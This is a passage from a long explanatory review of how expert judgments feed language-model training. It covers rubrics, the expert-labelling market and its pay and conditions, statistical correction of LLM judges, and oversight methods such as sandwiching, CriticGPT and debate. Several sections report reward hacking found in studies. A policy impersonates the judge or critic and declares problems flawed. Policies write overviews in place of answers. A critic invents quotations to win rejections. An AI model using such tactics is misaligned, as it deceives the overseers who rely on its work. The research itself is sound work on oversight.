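On pairs of reports held out from training, the learned rubrics favored the preferred report 65.7% of the time. The figure was 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote from the question alone, and 59.9% when GPT-5 compared the reports directly. A general rubric written by people did no better than guessing, at 48.8%.

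The experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical ceiling for rubrics and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. The real limit lies somewhere between 71.4% and about 92%, so better rubrics may still be possible. Lv and colleagues would be right if the experts all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. If every pair was equally hard, the earlier estimate for GDPval's experts would apply here too, and a rubric could match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

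The learned rubrics also worked as a reward. A research agent trained on them scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5 and 41.8 without this training. Language models do the scoring on that benchmark, so the result has some of the risks of using a model as a judge. Lv and colleagues did not compare the learned rubrics with expert-written ones for the same questions. Their method does make good use of experts' time, because the experts' comparisons yield rubrics for questions that no expert has seen.

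### What experts recognise but can't state

The main objection to rubrics is that experts have tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. A senior lawyer may sense that a brief is persuasive without being able to list what makes it so, and a rubric contains only what its author thought of in advance. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, a policy trained on rubrics will learn the parts of good work that are easiest to describe.

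The poor results of the legal rubrics and the failure of the general rubric in Lv's experiment both fit this objection. But if tacit knowledge explained why the lawyers did better with comparisons, the most experienced should have gained the most from them, and they gained the least. Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice put 55.7% of pairs in the intended order by comparison and 50.6% by rubric, while those with four to seven years got 74.3% and 55.5%. This fits a simpler explanation, that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one, for novices and experts alike. The senior lawyers may also have valued qualities that Claude's instructions didn't vary, in which case the intended order was a poor measure of their accuracy. Only seven lawyers had that much experience, so both explanations are tentative.

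Some of what experts can't state in advance can be written down later. The learned rubrics recovered criteria from experts' choices without the experts having to explain them. It also helps to look at real answers before writing criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote one set of checklists from the requests alone and another after showing the writing model several answers of varying quality and asking how they could fail. Training on the second set gave a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for the first. Experts would probably also write better criteria after reading a model's failures, though that experiment involved no experts.

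### Meeting the criteria without doing the job

A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric without being useful. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. For example, an overview of a business plan can mention every required topic without providing the actual plan. The researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

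Padding can also raise scores, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The effect was modest in Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5. Making its reports about a third longer raised the score by 1.1 points, and making them about a third shorter lowered it by 3.0. But GPT-5 had not been trained on these rubrics, and a model trained on them might learn to pad more effectively.

Supporters reply that rubrics can make cheating harder. A grader that checks only the final answer will accept a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize such reasoning in mathematics, and reports that a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. Explicit criteria are also easier to repair than a reward model, because a developer can read them and add any that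 are missing, as with the overviews.

Written criteria don't remove the judge's own weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave one of their judges written criteria, and policies still learned to exploit that judge. Repairs also depend on someone noticing the problem. Reading a few answers is enough to catch a policy that writes overviews, but only someone who already knows the right dose can notice an unsafe one that a vague criterion lets through.

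## Where do expert judgments come from, and how far can a few be stretched?

Developers mostly find experts through data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. These companies hire professionals as contractors, give them tasks and sell the results. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, follows Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao asks models questions from her own practice, such as whether a child with a fever should see a doctor, and steps in when an answer seems misleading or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade the answers with rubrics they write after consulting others in their field.

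### The market

An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, according to Gold. Most other figures come from the data companies. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star. In February it had put that daily figure at more than $1 million. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, also claims a network of over 100,000 experts and says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers.

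Mercor's figures are at least consistent with each other. A payout of $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year, or nearly three quarters of the $2 billion in annualized gross revenue the company reported in June. The payout averages about $930 a week for each of the 30,000 contractors. At Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, that would be a little over eight hours a week, so many of these experts probably treat the work as a side job.

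Pay varies widely. The table combines rates from Dagens PS, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The PYMNTS article draws on Bloomberg, and the Infobae article summarizes research by Julián Posada of Yale. Outlier is Scale AI's platform.

| Work | Hourly pay | Where the figure comes from |
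|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | up to $400 | recruiters' advertisements |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | recruiters' advertisements |
| Physicians | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Physicians in the United States | up to $180 | Outlier's advertisements |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| AI trainers in general | $31 on average | Mercor's summary of job-site data |
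| Swahili speakers in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Outlier's advertisements |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Outlier's advertisements |

Annotators can earn much less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS reported that one company recruiting Swedish speakers promised at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

One hour of expert time, at $111, for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data would cost about $3.7 million. A large developer can afford that. But GRPO compares many answers to each prompt, and an hour for each of 64 answers would cost about $234 million. That would cover only one pass through the prompts, and the policy keeps changing as it trains. Developers therefore buy a limited number of expert judgments and try to get more training signal from each one.

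### Recruitment and quality checks

Applicants usually start with a video interview with an AI avatar. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, but people with doctorates complain that they can't see why some get in and others don't. A low acceptance rate may reflect the number of applicants more than the quality of the selection.

Companies can then test annotators on gold-labelled items, which have a trusted answer that the annotator doesn't see. Suppose the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 17. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has an 87% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance. The test therefore rejects most weak annotators, but also about one in eight good ones. It can't identify anyone better than the experts who wrote the gold labels, because every disagreement with them counts as a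 mistake.

During annotation, a company can give some items to several annotators and have a reviewer check the results. Overlapping labels help find careless annotators and ambiguous items, but each extra label costs money that could have gone to labeling a new item.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes the work of Katya, a content marketer who had lost work to AI, on a project at Mercor. She and several hundred others invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and did not say what the data was for.

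Public projects can be more open. Six research institutions built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, with funding from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The paper *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes 77,000 instructions and a preference dataset of 100,000 items. It explains how the team recruited and trained annotators for the preference data, along with the tasks, criteria and quality assurance. It also separates "organic" instructions from synthetic and converted ones. Anyone training on bought data would want the same information, especially about which parts a model wrote.

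### What workers say about the conditions

Two days after Katya started, Mercor paused her project, and a few days later a manager announced that it had ended. She had liked the work and was counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

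Victoria, a communications expert who spoke to bianet under a false name, also enjoyed the work at first. Then the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so people had to compete for tasks. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms, and nearly all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

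Some of these complaints have led to lawsuits. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, though they deny breaking the law. As of November 17, 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. In Texas, a lawsuit against Mercor alleges that the company misclassifies lawyers, physicians and engineers as independent contractors, monitors their screens and deducts hours before paying them.

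Other experts are satisfied. Chiao sees her work as a way to make medical answers safer, and another physician told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matches his pay as a doctor. People with grievances may also be more willing to talk to reporters. None of these accounts measures whether the labels got worse, but they very likely did. Time pressure probably contributed to the errors Wen's evaluators made, and an expert who loses her pay for exceeding the time limit has reason to stop checking.

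She also has a reason to let a language model do the work, which is hard to detect because a verdict copied from a model looks like any other. A developer can ban this, as ProfBench did, but a ban is hard to enforce on people who work at home. Monitoring software can show that someone opened a chatbot on the monitored computer, but it can't detect one used on a phone. Accusations of cheating can also be mistaken. Dagens PS mentions a worker who denies cheating but lost an account and $3,000 in pay for completed work after being accused.

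If expert annotators copy their verdicts from a model, the developer pays expert prices for an LLM judge's labels. The developer also can't use those labels to find the judge's mistakes, because they contain the same mistakes.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Using an LLM judge without any expert labels can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 more, and model B the same 80 plus 10 more. The judge marks A right on the 80 questions they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong, so A scores 95. B scores only 90, although it is the better model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge will completely reverse the ranking whenever all the models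 it marks are strictly better than it in this way. They found a milder version with real models. When Llama 3 70B judged the ten best models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the ranking was badly scrambled, even though the judge was 79% accurate.

A small sample of expert labels can correct the judge's average. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

corrected score = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert − judge) on the small sample

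Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers, and experts also grade 200 others that the judge has graded:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 100 | 10 |
| Expert rejects | 36 | 54 |

On these 200 answers, the judge accepts 68% and the experts accept 55%, so the judge's acceptance rate is 13 percentage points too high. Subtracting 13 points from 70% gives a corrected score of 57%.

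The correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 3.3 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 55% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add very little precision. A weighted average of the two estimates, with the best weights of 0.57 for the corrected score and 0.43 for the experts' own average, gives 56% with a standard error of 3.0 points. Getting that precision from experts alone would take about 281 labels.

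If annotators had secretly copied 30% of the expert labels from the judge, the measured difference would shrink from 13 points to about 9, the corrected score would be 61%, and no one could detect the error from the data.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested this method and another called DSL on four datasets of fairly short texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference result than a small number of expert labels alone did. DSL did better overall but was less consistent across datasets. The study treated the expert labels as the truth, which is hard to assume in medicine because HealthBench's physicians disagreed with one another.

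### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much a judge can save in the best case. They define the sample efficiency factor τ as the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without the judge, divided by the number used with it. In the example it is 281/200, or about 1.4. They prove that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can exceed

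τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This limit applies even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2. Such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

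Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge misgrades 100 of the answers. Both are right 90% of the time, but the judge's usefulness depends on which answers it misgrades.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | What 100 expert labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers but catches every wrong one | 180 labels |
| It rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | about 125 labels |
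| It accepts all 100 wrong answers | 100 labels |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct, because it makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. In the worst case, it accepts every answer and saves no labels, even though it agrees with the truth 90% of the time.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge, τ stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities a judge assigned to each answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, helped somewhat but did not change the result for models stronger than the judge.

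The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample, that their labels are correct, and that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. The third assumption fails for tasks that are easier to check than to solve, where the judge may make fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes, the limit on τ rises from 2 to 4. Choosing which answers the experts see might also help, although in their tests this rarely increased the saving much.

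The theorem is also about measuring a model's average score, which is a different problem from training it. The 13-point correction doesn't identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong, and subtracting 13 points from every score would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. The corrected average is still useful for detecting reward hacking. If the judge's acceptance rate rises during training while the corrected score stays flat, the policy is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors.

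### Accepting some bias

Unbiased methods must work however badly the judge behaves, which makes them imprecise when labels are scarce. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a method that limits how bad the judge can be. They describe the judge by two rates, the share of failures it flags (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (here the FPR). These determine how many answers it flags overall:

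share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate

In the example, the judge flagged 54 of the 90 answers the experts rejected, for a TPR of 60%, and 10 of the 110 good answers, for an FPR of 9%. Since it flagged 30% of the large sample, the failure rate there should be about 41%. But the two rates come from small samples and could easily be somewhat off.

Shen and colleagues therefore estimate all three quantities together, restricting the judge's two rates to plausible ranges. These ranges can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they came from the expert labels. With the numbers above, their formula would keep the TPR between about 54% and 66% and the FPR between about 7% and 13%. The ranges are deliberately narrow to reduce random error, but each has only a 75% chance of containing the true rate, and when it doesn't, the estimate becomes biased.

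This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately for each group lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more expert labels. These are best-case figures, and the gains were largest when there were few labels.

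Using outside knowledge to set limits on a judge's error rates could save more expert judgments, but it is risky. For example, a developer might base the limits on error rates it measured on last year's model. Judges can do worse on a stronger model's answers, as Wang found, so the judge's true error rates on the new model could fall outside those limits.

### From graded proofs to automatic labels

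Expert labels can go much further if developers use them to train a better judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random selection of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's problems and predicts its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its predicted score and the expert's, so predicting 1 when the expert gave 0.5 earned 0.5.

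The verifier could still earn the full reward for a flawed proof by inventing a flaw, as long as its score was right. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws a critique identified were real. Including the meta-verifier's verdict in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

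The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. As that model improved, its errors became subtler and took the mathematicians longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier examines each new proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the critique several times, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
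3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no critique holds up, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the dataset.

Checking a proof repeatedly helps because finding a flaw is harder than confirming one. If a single check has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, eight independent checks have a 94% chance. But if the verifier can't recognize that kind of flaw, the proof gets a perfect score however many times it is checked, and the next verifier is then trained to rate the proof as sound.

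In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure. The finished model provides better evidence because mathematicians, rather than the verifier, graded its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Shao and colleagues do not report how many expert labels they needed, so we cannot tell how much training each one supported.

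This is consistent with Dorner's theorem, which does not cover a judge trained for a task where checking is easier than solving. The same approach may work less well for a treatment plan, which contains less of the evidence a verifier needs.

### Trained judges go out of date

A judge trained on expert labels learns from the mistakes of the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges evaluate answers from newer models. The study used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and divided the answering models into an older or smaller group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a newer or larger group, which solved about 45%. Each judge chose between a right and a wrong answer by the same model. The researchers trained three base models in three ways, producing nine kinds of judge.

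All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers when they had trained on the weaker models' answers. At least part of the problem was old training data, because training on the stronger models' answers improved all nine. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. The gain from newer data was small for judges trained only to imitate good verdicts and largest for those trained by direct preference optimization. Judges trained on the newer answers still did well on the older ones, and continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave the most balanced results.

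Expert comparisons of two answers therefore lose value as models improve, and a developer has to keep buying new comparisons. A reference answer stays correct for longer, but its question may become too easy to be useful. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he expects no model to solve for two years, but when he gives them to the latest ChatGPT, he sees the answer half an hour later.

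### Users as a source of labels

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These labels cost little and always concern current models. Users also know what they meant by their questions, while outside experts often have to guess. But many users click without reading, and a developer can't test users with gold-labelled items because it doesn't choose their questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify the careful ones. The two answers come from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. If careful users prefer A's answer with probability μ, a given user chooses it with probability

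½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always compares carefully. Suppose μ is 0.7, half of users are fully attentive, and the other half click at random. A user who picks A in 7 of 10 comparisons has about a 70% chance of being attentive. If she picks A in 65 of 100, the chance is about 98%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, and the developer then trains only on labels from those who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting models.

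The method still needs some trusted labels because the users' choices alone aren't enough to estimate μ. If a user picks A 60% of the time, she may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts or engineers label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. With 50 labels and a true value of 0.7, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, rough but enough to rule out the more extreme explanations. A few expert labels could then help filter the choices of a very large number of users.

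However, attentive users can be wrong. A user who reads both answers carefully may prefer the one that flatters her, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. If model A is better on average but also more flattering, the filter will count her choices as evidence of care. It may also discard careful users with unusual needs that model B serves better. A parent who asks about a child's dose of ibuprofen can judge whether the answer is clear, but usually not whether the dose is safe.

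## Can a weaker evaluator be helped to judge a stronger model?

A parent who can't tell whether the ibuprofen dose a model recommends is safe could probably check it if someone pointed out that it exceeds the maximum on the package. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of models that are better at a task than their evaluators, aims to provide such help. The goal is to prevent the evaluator's mistakes, whereas work on weak-to-strong generalisation accepts them in the hope that the trained model won't copy them. The helper is usually another model, which may be wrong, so the evaluator also has to tell good help from bad.

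### Sandwiching

Researchers can test whether help works only on tasks where the evaluator doesn't know the answer but someone else does. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. When they think they have succeeded, the experts check the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians would then grade the advice.

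Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which participants could question a chatbot but not retrain it, and known answers took the place of the experts. They hired ten people through Surge AI, split them into two groups of five, and gave each group 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of them specialised. The other answered questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. The chatbot often made mistakes, but people using it scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

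These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on the stories), because the design requires people who lack the relevant skill. Also, nobody had trained the chatbot to persuade the participants. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to persuade people on a similar reading task, people accepted more wrong answers than before.

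### Models that write critiques

A developer can train a model to point out errors, rather than relying on evaluators to ask the right questions. Saunders and colleagues did this for summaries in 2022. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that the model-written critiques helped people find flaws, and that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether a critic can still find the flaws as models get larger therefore depends on which of these two abilities grows faster.

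OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that critiques programs. Contractors who usually produced training data for ChatGPT edited subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings by RLHF.

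The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Without them, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is right, which is the problem critiques are supposed to solve. When the contractors ranked critiques of unaltered programs, they agreed with each other less, and the critics trained on those rankings were worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that human raters had marked as flawless, although most of these examples contained no code. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly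 because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

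A higher λ gives longer critiques. The right setting depends on how common errors are, because false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when few programs contain serious bugs.

Contractors who edited a critique drafted by CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Editing a draft suits evaluators who can verify a specific complaint but might not have thought of it themselves. A contractor who doesn't know the software library in question can neither think of the complaint nor verify it.

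### How debate works

CriticGPT learned from people who knew where the bug was. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the critic's reward comes from the judge's verdict, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The version that Kenton and colleagues used for training works as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same policy, with different instructions, acts as a critic and attacks the solution.
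3. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of eight verdicts favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The critic and the judge both reason privately first, and training improves both at once. In Wang's experiments, a judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. If a critic had pointed out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, the judge would have had to check only that sum.

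The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Debate therefore works only if true objections are easier to make convincing than false ones, which may not be the case for every judge or subject.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a story they couldn't read in full. Later studies found gains when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but these gains may have come more from the quotations than from the arguments. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate often helped little. These tests mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from such training. It used reading comprehension questions,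 and each debater had to defend an assigned answer.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their results in August 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy began slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used them as a verifiable reward.

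Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write remarks in its solutions as if they came from the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

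Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. In the earlier example, where the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 20% to 80%, the MCC would fall from 0.57 to 0. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

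Peak accuracy on problems held out from training was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the verifiable reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This is more useful in practice, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

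The comparison uses only three runs without a critic, four with one (under different word limits and instructions) and one with the verifiable reward. If another run with the verifiable reward had peaked one point higher, the recovered share would be 37%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The problems and the training algorithm are also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

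Some simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. Having the policy write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that was not trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

### Weak judges and dishonest critics

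In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with only a critic. The solver's reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

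The critic's behavior was less encouraging. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the problem and wrote its accusations in capital letters. Even with the normal judge, it objected to the wording of problems and, late in training, rarely conceded that a solution was right. It had instructions to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to seek rejections instead because training rewarded them.

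Training also soon taught the solver to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally instructed solver. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency the model acquired in training.

They also checked whether the critic could recognise errors. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for matching known answers, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognise mistakes but had trouble getting the judge to accept its findings, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or didn't change in response to the critiques.

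### Why the critiques had to be short

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit and grew much longer. The critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers then penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced. They think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But 150 words is too few to explain a subtle error properly, and many errors in a legal memo or a treatment plan would need more space.

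Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but a different outcome. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The policy could already solve most of them, so the other researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. This explanation is plausible but untested. The critic's behavior also resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw before they limited the length of critiques, so the rules of the debate may explain the difference as much as the problems do.

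A model can improve in training even as its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 30% for right answers and from 20% to 5% for wrong ones. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.6 to 0.25, but training still favors right answers.

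### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts without training a policy on them. Five stronger models wrote solutions to programming problems or to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and a weaker model judged each solution. In one condition, called consultancy, the stronger model also defended its solution unopposed. In the other, a critic decided whether it agreed with the solution, a choice the critic in Kenton's experiment did not have, and then argued for its view.

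The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 changed under debate compared with consultancy. It also shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge checked the solution itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
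| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues consider that figure more reliable.

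The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles by itself, yet it benefited about as much as the others. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without help, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critique. Its critic was no better at spotting errors than the judge itself, so relying on the critic didn't improve its judgments.

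The study can't show whether one condition would be enough, because it covered five pairings and the two conditions were either both present or both absent in each. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. A developer can at least test both conditions in advance on problems with known answers.

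In the successful pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. Having a second model defend the solution brought no comparable benefit on the programming problems, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Further rounds of argument did not help either. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate.

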